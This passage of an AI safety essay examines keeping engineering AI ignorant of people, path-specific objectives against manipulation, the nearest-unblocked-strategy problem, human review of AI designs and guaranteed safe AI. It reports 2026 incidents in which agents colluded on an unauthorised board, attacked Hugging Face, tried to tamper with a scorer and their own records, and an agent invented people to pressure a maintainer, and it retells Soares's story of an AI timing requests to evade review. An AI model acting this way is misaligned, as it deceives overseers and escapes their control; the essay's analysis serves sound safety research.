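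All these tools solve problems that people had already defined clearly, with data that people had collected or computed. Designing a nanofactory would involve thousands of different problems, many of which nobody has yet defined. Ngo suggested that humans could get much more out of less general AIs by doing the parts those AIs can't. This has worked with the protein tools on projects where a team of specialists can understand how the steps fit together. Nobody has shown that it works for a machine whose design is too complicated for any team to follow.

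### Why companies train on human text

Most of the leading AI companies have focused on general models trained on human-written text. This text contains centuries of reasoning that a model can learn from directly, whereas a system trained on abstract problems would have to rediscover much of it. These general models now do scientific work too. GPT-5, for instance, has done experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory and can also write a persuasive email.

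A general model can also build on what scientists write for each other, which a system ignorant of people couldn't do. For example, a protein model that takes in sequences can't read a scientist's notes on why last year's experiments failed.

This makes the commenter's doubt about usefulness look reasonable. A company that withheld human text would give up the easiest known source of general ability while its competitors kept using it. Pure engineering systems seem more likely to stay in use where they are better at the job, as AlphaFold was at protein folding, than where builders accept a worse system because it is safer.

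### Can builders filter people out?

Builders might instead train a general model and leave out only the knowledge they consider dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they used a list of terms to flag documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. This increased the computation required by less than 1%.

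The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the subject. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times as well as earlier safeguards applied after training. But when the researchers supplied the missing information in a prompt, the models could use it.

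Other results vary. In the same month, Anthropic reported a filter that lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published a study in which they filtered out medicine by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering also worked better as their models grew, which is encouraging, though even the largest were small by commercial standards.

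None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of people, which would be much harder. Dangerous biology appears in a small share of documents, but almost everything that people write reveals something about how they think. Chemists write papers to convince their readers, and people who write repair manuals anticipate their readers' mistakes. Suppose half of a training set of ten trillion tokens reveals something useful about people, and a filter catches 99% of it. The remaining 1% is 50 billion tokens, more than 160 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attempts to restore the missing biology. Keeping a system ignorant of people probably requires leaving ordinary language out of its training data altogether, as the builders of AlphaFold did. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested virtual worlds, which a computer generates by rule, as another source of training data.

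The result with prompts is a further difficulty because an engineering system would receive requests, corrections and interruptions from its users, which all contain information about people. A weak system might learn nothing from them, but a strong one whose experiments kept being interrupted at six o'clock on Fridays would have good reason to find out why. The better it was at science, the sooner it would succeed. Filtering can therefore delay, but not permanently prevent, a system learning enough about people to manipulate them. The delay could still be useful if the system finished its task and stopped before it had learned much.

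### What ignorance would not fix

If the ignorance does last, the heating program has no tenants in its simulation, so it no longer finds the plan to falsify the thermometers. But sealing the vents still lowers the bill. The program could count the harm to tenants against that plan only if its goal gave some weight to their health, and a goal can't give weight to something the program can't represent.

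The behaviorist genie is a partial answer, because it is ignorant only of minds. It could know that people need oxygen, that certain chemicals poison them and that crushing kills them. A designer could tell it to keep the air within safe limits without explaining what tenants believe about their thermometers. This may be enough for many engineering jobs, and building safety standards already work in much the same way.

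But knowledge of what harms a body can also be used to harm one. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described what happened when they reversed a safety feature in their drug-design software. The software normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. They made it look for toxicity instead, as an exercise for a conference on the misuse of science, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as dangerous. The software had no model of anyone's mind and deceived nobody. A designer who removed its knowledge of toxicity would have prevented this, but would also have made it unable to avoid poisonous drugs. (Objectives that ignore effects through people take a different approach, and let a system know about people without giving it a reason to influence them.)

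A system could perhaps learn to recognise when a plan involves people without learning much about them. Rathi and Radford found that they could train their filtered models to refuse medical questions even though the models knew little medicine. An engineering system might similarly stop and ask whenever a design could affect someone. But a new bacterium or coolant can affect everyone on Earth, as CFCs did, even if its design doesn't mention people. To notice such effects, the system would need to trace the physical consequences as far as human bodies.

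Some harms don't involve bodies. A system that knew only about bodies could take apart an empty family home for its bricks, or flood a valley after everyone had left, without recognizing any harm. People object to these things because of what they remember, own and care about, and a behaviorist genie doesn't know about any of that. Its designers would have to list such harms by hand, and it would have no reason to avoid any they forgot.

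## What does a rule against manipulation remove, and what does it leave?

Designers could let a system know about people but give it nothing to gain from influencing them, instead of keeping it ignorant of them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this with a non-manipulation constraint exact enough for us to calculate what it changes.

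Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs the users of a news app should hold, and an app that steered those beliefs on purpose could do a lot of damage. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to influence the beliefs than reward a system for producing the right ones.

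### Taking people out of the score

Suppose a system runs a data centre and scores points for the computing work it completes, while a human operator decides how much of the building's capacity it may use. Farquhar and colleagues would draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which a square represents the system's action, a diamond represents its score, and arrows run from causes to effects. One chain of arrows leads from the action to the machines and then to the score. Another leads from the action to the operator's opinion, then to the capacity he grants, and then to the score.

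The system may have an incentive to control the operator's opinion because of the chain that runs through him. In a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when arrows lead from the action, through that variable, to the score. Leaving the operator's opinion out of the scoring formula doesn't rule out this incentive, because his opinion still changes the capacity, which changes the score.

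Farquhar and colleagues therefore change how the system evaluates an action a. An ordinary system picks the action with the highest expected U(a), where U is its total score. A system with a path-specific objective maximizes U(a, Z₀) instead. Z is the delicate state, here the operator's opinion, and Z₀ is the opinion the operator would have held if the system had taken some default action, such as carrying on as usual.

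The system can calculate this by simulating each action with the operator's opinion fixed at Z₀. The real operator can still change his mind, but the system gains nothing when he does. Designers can estimate Z₀ by simulating a policy they trust, by following a rule for how the opinion usually changes, or by assuming it stays the same. The estimate must not depend on the action the system is considering, because then the incentive to influence his opinion would return. When effects play out over several steps, experiments alone can't measure this quantity, so designers need a good simulation or further assumptions.

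In the first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as though the person stays on the path, so it takes the long path and earns 1 point.

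Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After that, it took the short path. They think this flexibility is often useful, because the agent still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. But nothing in its score rewards it for rescuing the person.

### Harm as a by-product

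The second test used a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more active on the platform, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. An ordinary recommender can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated those tastes as delicate, and scored each recommender as though it had not changed them.

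All three ways of estimating Z₀ slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. In their example of how stability could fail, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them, so a recommender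 that simply picks interesting content radicalizes them without any incentive to do so.

The method does even less to prevent physical side effects. Suppose the data centre's system is comparing three plans. In Plan A, it persuades the operator to grant more capacity. In Plan B, it drains the local groundwater to cool the machines so they can run faster. In Plan C, it follows the ordinary process.

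| Plan | Points gained through the operator | Other points | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: persuade the operator | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| B: drain the groundwater | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C: ordinary process | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An unconstrained system picks A. Once effects through the operator no longer count, A is worth only 2, so the system picks B. The rule has worked as its designers intended, because the system doesn't manipulate the operator, but B dries up the neighbours' wells.

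Whether the rule has made things better depends on harms that the score leaves out. Suppose the dry wells do the neighbours 7 points of harm, so B is really worth 2. If A would have done 5 points of harm, it was worth 5, and the rule has made things worse. If the extra capacity would have done 12 points of harm, A was worth −2, and the rule has helped. The harmless Plan C is better than both at 6, and the system would have chosen it under the rule if B had scored only 5.

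The designers could not protect the groundwater by declaring it delicate too. The points for B come from the water in the cooling pipes, and the falling level of the water left in the ground is a by-product that adds nothing to them. The system therefore has no incentive to lower the groundwater, so the declaration has none to remove. The declaration would also make the system evaluate B as though the groundwater stayed at its usual level however much it pumped. The system would then ignore the risk of running out, which might otherwise have made it pump less.

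The same thing happens with the operator. Suppose nobody can persuade him, so A is impossible, but there is an even chance that he would notice the pumping early and stop it before it earned anything. For an ordinary system that took this into account, B would have an expected score of 4.5, so it would choose C. A path-specific objective scores B as if the operator behaved as he would have by default, so B still gets 9 and the system loses a good reason for restraint. But it also gains nothing by hiding the pumps from him, whereas the ordinary system could get its 9 points back by doing so. The constrained system would therefore drain the groundwater openly, which at least gives people a chance to object.

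A path-specific objective also gives the system no credit for honest persuasion. If half the building is idle, the operator would probably like to know, but the system gets no credit for any capacity he grants after hearing about it. A penalty for manipulation alone would avoid this problem, but it would need a reliable test for manipulation. A penalty for any change in the operator's opinions would be worse, since it would give the system a reason to keep news of the dry wells from him. A path-specific objective doesn't create that incentive, because it leaves the system indifferent to his opinions.

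### Where the search goes next

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers add a penalty to rule out the plan a system's search has settled on, the next-best plan may be the one most like it that the penalty doesn't cover.

The entry illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. They penalize giving people drugs by force, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they penalize that too, it plans to pay people to administer the drugs, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize persuasion, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their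 own opiates.

In this story, penalties on physical plans lead the AI to influence people, and the penalty on persuasion leads it back to a physical plan. In the data centre, the first alternative to Plan A might also involve people. If the designers declare only the operator's opinion delicate, a plan to persuade his deputy could still score the full 10 points. They could fix this by treating everyone's opinions as delicate, and the system would then choose the groundwater plan.

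Arbital gives three conditions for this problem. The system must search for anything that meets some criterion, so that blocking one plan leaves similar ones available. The domain must be too complicated for people to list all the alternatives. And people must be unable to specify exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, designers who wanted to rule out the centre square could check that no other square served the same purpose. In chess the alternatives are too many to list, but the rules define a win exactly, so a program doesn't need endless corrections.

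Much of engineering lies between chess and the happiness example. For a tool such as BindCraft, which only proposes protein sequences, designers can specify the possible outputs and test the results in a laboratory. Running a data centre is more open-ended, since the system can affect water, power, noise and traffic, and nobody has a complete list of its possible effects. Rerouting therefore seems a more serious problem for systems that manage whole projects than for systems that design single parts.

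One commenter agreed with nearly all of this but drew a different conclusion. He thought that sensible people wouldn't build a system that maximizes something by any method except a few forbidden ones, because the design "looks totally doomed". He preferred to build systems that don't maximize an explicit goal. The entry's author suspected that such systems would still search for the maximum of something once somebody worked out the details. They didn't settle the question. Arbital recommends giving the AI a list of approved strategies instead of a list of forbidden ones. In the data centre, this would leave only Plan C, which is safe because it is ordinary. It would also rule out any better method that nobody had thought to approve.

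Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes a different failure, in which an AI can still deceive people despite training meant to prevent it. In his story, an AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal checks that stop deceptive thoughts. The AI notices that very long instructions lead to long delays, which happen because the operators are reviewing them. It can't think about that, since the checks block any thought about avoiding review, so it treats the delay as a technical fault.

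When its attempts to understand the fault keep stalling, the AI translates the problem into an abstract puzzle about a network. It represents the operators as points in the network, with numbers for how carefully each one checks its work. The checks for deception have never had to recognise it in this form, so nothing stops the AI from solving the puzzle. The solution is to send the long instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen much shorter requests. Each step, such as looking at a problem from another angle, is a habit people would want in a good engineer.

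Soares calls his story unlikely and far too specific, and it is not evidence that any real system works this way. He argues that the advantage of deceiving the operators is a fact about the AI's situation, which training the AI to avoid certain thoughts does not change. A system that is good at finding useful facts may therefore come across it again in another form. He sees at least two solutions. Designers could make sure that the AI never combines its abilities in this way, which he thinks requires a much deeper understanding of its mind than people have, or they could make sure that deception would not help.

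A path-specific objective is meant to make it false. If the system evaluates each plan as though the reviewers behave as usual, a plan scores no higher for getting past them by careful timing. But this works only if the designers include the reviewers in the diagram. If they treat the delay as a property of the laboratory's equipment, as the AI in the story did, the timing trick still raises the plan's score just as much. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the right diagram is hard in real settings. The system must also actually evaluate its plans this way, and training doesn't guarantee that.

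### People hold the permissions and the off switch

Despite these problems, there is a good case that closing the human route would remove most of the danger. Plan B needs pumps, electricity, pipes and probably a drilling permit. People own or control all of these, and they can switch the pumps off. Suppose it would take 200 days to drain the groundwater at a steady rate, and a hydrologist notices the falling level on day 20. If nobody has misled her or the operator, they can stop the pumps when a tenth of the water has gone. On this view, a physical plan becomes a catastrophe only when people let it continue, and the surest way to get them to do that is to influence what they believe. (RAND's researchers similarly listed persuasion and concealment among the abilities an AI would need to cause human extinction.)

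AI is also further ahead of people at persuasion than at most kinds of physical engineering. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a persuader that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

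The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than it did.

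In another experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and volunteers could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

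For the data centre, this suggests a simple safeguard of limiting how much and how fast the system can write to its operator. The operator would lose some useful information, and the system would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

The experiments show that the AI can persuade people, not that it is inclined to, because the researchers told it to persuade. The participants were also strangers who had signed up for a survey, and most had little to lose by changing their minds. An operator who would have to answer to his employer might be much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters a lot for elections but less for permissions, because an operator has to agree only once. In the fundraising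 experiment, a small example of this, there was no detectable effect on new donations months later, but the first donations had already been made.

The argument from permissions also has weak points. It works only if the harm is slow enough to stop and somebody who understands it can see it, which was not the case with the early damage from CFCs. It also depends on people keeping control of machines unless someone persuades them to give it up, but an AI might take control by breaking into the machines.

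### What agents did in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 give some evidence about which route AI agents take when both are open. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings.

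Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They also tried to alter records of their own actions.

In this incident, the agents mostly used technical means rather than manipulating people. They worked hard to deceive a scoring program, but according to Greenblatt they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A representative example of the worst cases was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description. A rule against only the manipulation of people would therefore not have applied to most of the incident. However, the agents also tried to alter the kind of records that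 people rely on when they investigate, so the technical actions weren't completely separate from manipulation.

The human route was more prominent in the second incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

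Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which fits the argument that manipulating people is useful to a system with almost any goal. The incident also supports the argument about permissions, since the agent started deceiving a person at the point where a person could say no. In the Hugging Face incident, the main obstacle was a program, and the agents mostly worked on getting past it. In both incidents, the agents seem to have searched for whatever would get them past the next obstacle, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

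AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It isn't sure how far the agents understood that their actions were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one long sequence by a single agent, so they can't be used to reliably estimate how often agents take such actions.

The incident also doesn't test rerouting, because AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid influencing people. But in some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. A ban on manipulation could have a similar effect if it made a hard task look impossible. However, the agent also went beyond its task in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

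These events were digital and apply only partly to physical work. An agent attacking a computer can make hundreds of attempts in a day, and a failed attempt barely sets it back. Physical projects are slower and would probably involve many more people who could refuse, so the software maintainer's experience may be a better guide to them than the attack on Hugging Face.

On the other hand, computers already control many pumps, valves and laboratory robots. An AI that broke into one of these computers could change something physical without asking anyone, and some physical damage, such as an emptied aquifer, can't be reversed by restoring a backup. The incidents make it more believable that an AI would try to break in if a goal required it. They aren't evidence for the direct hazard claim, because none of the agents was designing or building anything physical.

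### Where developers rank manipulation

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to require special safeguards. Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear regularly on these lists, but the companies have disagreed about whether to include manipulation.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of critical capabilities and grouped it with weapons and cyberattacks as a form of misuse. Anthropic's policy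 of October 2024, since rewritten, mentioned highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because Anthropic thought nobody understood the ability well enough.

European rules have narrowed this difference. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies are expected to assess four risks from their most capable models: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. All three companies signed it.

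OpenAI's decision makes some sense by its own standard. Its 2025 framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A conversation that shifts someone's view of a policy by 13 points, most of which wears off within a year, doesn't obviously belong in that category. But this standard treats persuasion as a harm in its own right, whereas the AISI agent used it as one step in a cyberattack. A company could rate a model's persuasion and hacking abilities as individually tolerable and still underestimate a system that uses each to make up for the other's limits.

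Google DeepMind's version doesn't fully solve this, because it focuses on people who misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause severe harm. An AI that persuades one operator to grant more capacity, for its own reasons, is a different case. Plan B would be even easier to miss, because it involves no weapons, hacking or persuasion. A company would have to look for it in the engineering work.

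## Would human review catch a dangerous design?

People could stop the groundwater plan more easily if the data centre's system had to describe it to somebody before starting the pumps. Suppose an engineering system only writes plans, never misleads anyone about them, and leaves people to decide which ones to carry out. The safety this adds depends on how well reviewers can spot dangers in plans they could not have written themselves.

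### Retyping and refusing

When Ngo raised this idea in 2021, Yudkowsky asked what criterion the machine would use to choose the plans people see, and where the extra safety was supposed to come from. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a protein laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. Soares pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but thought a single extra command would turn a system that describes plans into one that executes them.

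He is right about retyping. A typist who copies a sequence she doesn't understand adds only a short delay and perhaps a few errors. But a reviewer can also refuse, so any extra safety comes from the chance that she recognises a bad plan.

Yudkowsky thinks human review has only a tiny chance of catching the danger in the designs he has in mind. In his conversation with Shah, he complained that optimists describe helpful AI too abstractly, and he gave the concrete example of megabytes of instructions for where small manipulators should lay trillions of atoms. He concluded that "no human could possibly check what all those instructions were supposed to do".

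Ten megabytes might hold a million instructions. At five seconds each, a team of 35 people could read them all in a working week, but they still wouldn't know what the machine does, because that depends on how all its parts act together. Chip designers have the same problem with processors that contain billions of transistors. They manage by using software to check the design and by building it from components that other engineers have already measured. Molecular machinery still lacks such components.

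Ngo asked whether it would help to limit the system to a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a very safe system of that kind, one that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. He thought the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He asked why, if people could carry out a short outline, it had been too hard for them to think of.

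For some kinds of work, a solution can be fairly easy to check even when it is hard to find. A chemist who might need her whole career to find the right catalyst among 10,000 candidates can test a one-line suggestion in a week. But this doesn't help much with a nanofactory, because nobody could build one from a one-line hint.

### How far does review raise the bar?

Shah argued that written plans can cause extinction only if they are so complicated that the people carrying them out don't realise where they lead. He therefore expected human review, along with other partial safeguards, to raise the level of capability needed for a disaster, perhaps by enough. Yudkowsky replied that this was no significant improvement if the plans were supposed to save the world once people carried them out. He thought plans too weak to be dangerous would be as useless as his "very safe rock".

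They disagree about whether, as systems improve, plans good enough to end the danger will come before plans too complicated to review. Neither man had a measurement of when either kind of plan would appear. The order could also differ by field. Review might work well for batteries and heating systems even if it is hopeless for self-replicating machines.

AI could also make the reviewers more capable. Shah suggested assistants that inspect another system's neural network, label its parts in terms people understand, and search for inputs that would make it behave badly. Yudkowsky had thought of similar tools, but expected them to give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them without giving them a way to make the systems stop. That is a serious objection to relying on inspection to fix a system, but a weaker one to using it in review, because reviewers who see such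 a warning can reject the plan without knowing how to repair the system that produced it. Yudkowsky also worried that even a careful company could then only wait for a less careful one to go ahead.

Reviewers usually improve by learning from their mistakes, but Yudkowsky argued that they can't do this with the most dangerous designs. Nobody could have an AI build a billion nanosystems, label the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, and train it on the labels, because the first lethal one would kill everyone who could label it. He also doubted that people could tell good designs from bad ones. His argument about learning from mistakes applies only when a single mistake could kill everyone. Enough people would survive a bad coolant or a leaking chemical plant to learn from it, even if the damage were terrible.

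### A trap, or a plan that arrives too late

A commenter on the Ngo and Yudkowsky exchange described one way that a request for a "nanobot plan" could end in an accident. The AI returns a plan that looks like the requested design but is a booby trap. If the reviewers can't see the difference, they have to be confident that the AI was trying to make what they asked for, which the commenter thought meant solving the whole alignment problem. Requiring the AI to be honest would help if it had set the trap deliberately. It would help less if the AI answered every question truthfully but the reviewers didn't know what to ask.

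In the commenter's other case, the reviewers fully understand the plan but weren't clever enough to invent it. The commenter found this hard to believe but accepted it for the sake of argument. Reviewers would then catch a dangerous design, but the AI might already have done harm while searching for it.

A plan that requires new insights probably requires a system that sets itself smaller goals along the way. The system might harmlessly reread a journal article to learn more about the chemistry of boron, but taking over more computers would also help it learn. The commenter knew of no way to build a powerful agent that would definitely take only actions like reading and never actions like seizing computers.

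In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents broke in without first submitting a plan for approval. A reviewer who saw only their final answers would have seen the attack too late, so the people in charge also have to control what a system can reach while it works.

### The generator in the garage

Another commenter replied that neither of these was the most important kind of failure, and preferred an example in which the AI does exactly what somebody asked. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines asking a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works, he puts the plans online, and soon much of the world has clean, cheap power. But he never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered that it could, though nothing in his request called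 for that information. Eventually other people work out how to convert the design, and anyone with a garage can build a nuclear weapon.

No one in this story sets a trap, and the model doesn't escape or deceive anybody, so a constraint against manipulation would change nothing. The harm isn't purely physical, though, because the generator does no damage until somebody decides to make a bomb, whereas CFCs did damage without anyone misusing them.

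Wentworth concludes from the story that limiting an AI to actions people can undo doesn't help, because nobody can take back a published design, and an AI that can't share information is of little use. He also compares AI tools to a table saw, which is safe only if the person using it is careful. Relying on the user's care is normally good enough, because anyone can see how a saw might hurt them. But people want powerful AI mainly for problems too complicated for them to understand, and the dangers in those problems are hard to see too.

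Shah objected in the comments that nothing is inherently safe, and that an argument about risk has to show that the risk is large. Wentworth answered that a system's designers roll the dice once if they deal with a hazard themselves, but if they leave it to the users, the dice are rolled every time anyone uses the system, and some of those rolls will go badly. He would rather have something like the table saws that stop when the blade touches skin.

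Shah replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, so the risk from each new use could keep shrinking. To use invented numbers, if every new design has a 1% chance of hiding a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 designs is about 63%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each design, the total chance stays below 10%, however many designs follow. If the risk stayed at 1% but reviewers always caught nine out of ten hidden disasters, the chance for the first 100 designs would also be just under 10%, but would keep rising after that.

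Long-term safety depends heavily on whether people keep getting better at review. Shah's argument is convincing for tools whose failures are small and visible, but less so for the generator, because its first failure puts a bomb within everyone's reach and the designers can't recall the plans.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, described how a language model's training could keep it from warning about a dangerous design. Suppose every easy fusion design can become a bomb, and 99% of the people who invent one notice this and keep quiet. The other 1% publish an article explaining how to build theirs. A model that only predicts what people would write will produce the article of somebody who didn't notice the danger, so its output could miss a problem that almost any expert would have seen. This applies most directly to a model that only imitates published text. Companies now give their models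 a lot of further training, which could teach them to mention such dangers.

Other readers thought the story was more about misuse than alignment, and wanted to keep powerful models and dangerous designs away from the public. That would stop a malicious user from asking for a bomb, but not a well-meaning one from asking for a generator and sharing the design. Another reader said that a design isn't enough to make a weapon, since a truck driver had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, and such a person still lacks the material. This is a good reason not to treat every dangerous document as a disaster, but in the story, everyone who builds a generator already has the parts.

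Now that the story exists, a review board can add a question about weapons to its checklist, but it will still miss hazards that nobody has thought to list. The board could ask the AI which questions to ask, which might help a lot. But if the AI answers that a design can't become a bomb and gives reasons the board can't follow, the board still has to trust the AI.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that a system should help only when it believes the user both wants something and understands its consequences. Before handing over the generator, it would discuss the effects on society until the user understood and approved of them. But a system kept ignorant of people couldn't hold this conversation, and one with a path-specific objective would get no credit for it, so measures against manipulation can also make a system worse at warning people.

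### What a machine can check

Mathematics has a much better way to check work that nobody could have written. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The check works regardless of how long the proof is or whether its author was trying to please anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

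People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a one-page statement is far easier than reading a thousand-page proof, so the checker removes most of the reviewers' work.

Ngo guessed that science is more dangerous than this kind of mathematics partly because people need to understand and judge the results, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky's other reasons were that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. These features also make scientific results harder to check, because the correctness of a physical design, unlike that of a proof, depends on what the world is like.

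Engineers therefore test their designs, either in a model or in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a dangerous AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even hide a flaw in an AI model so that it is practically impossible to find without knowing what triggers it.

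Even a clean test record is limited evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That overstates the evidence a little, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of a clean record over a million miles. Testers would need about three million miles without an intervention to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The result also applies only while the roads stay similar, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

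Adding checks helps most when the checks fail for different reasons. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. But a second human reviewer adds almost nothing if both reviewers studied the same chemistry and neither has heard of a hazard.

Better theory can do more than extra testing. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. After engineers understood structures better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is encouraging for advocates of review, because the people who approve bridges can use equations that apply to bridges nobody has built yet, rather than having to imagine every possible collapse. But that understanding took decades to develop, and many bridges collapsed in the meantime.

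### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want something similar for AI systems. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence that anyone can audit, ideally a formal proof, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the model

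For a controller at the chemical plant, the world model might be a set of equations for pressure, temperature and flow, and the specification might require that toxic material never leaves the building. The verifier would look for a proof that the controller keeps the material inside under every condition the model allows. If it can't find one, it might instead prove that the chance of a leak is below one in a million per year.

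This directly addresses the problem of megabytes of instructions, because people would read only the model and the specification, and a machine would check the proof. Reviewers wouldn't need to understand or trust the AI that wrote the design, since Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee would hold even if that AI remained a black box. They rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Relying on the intuitions of a pool of human judges is level 1. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that nothing pushes it to keep searching for a higher score.

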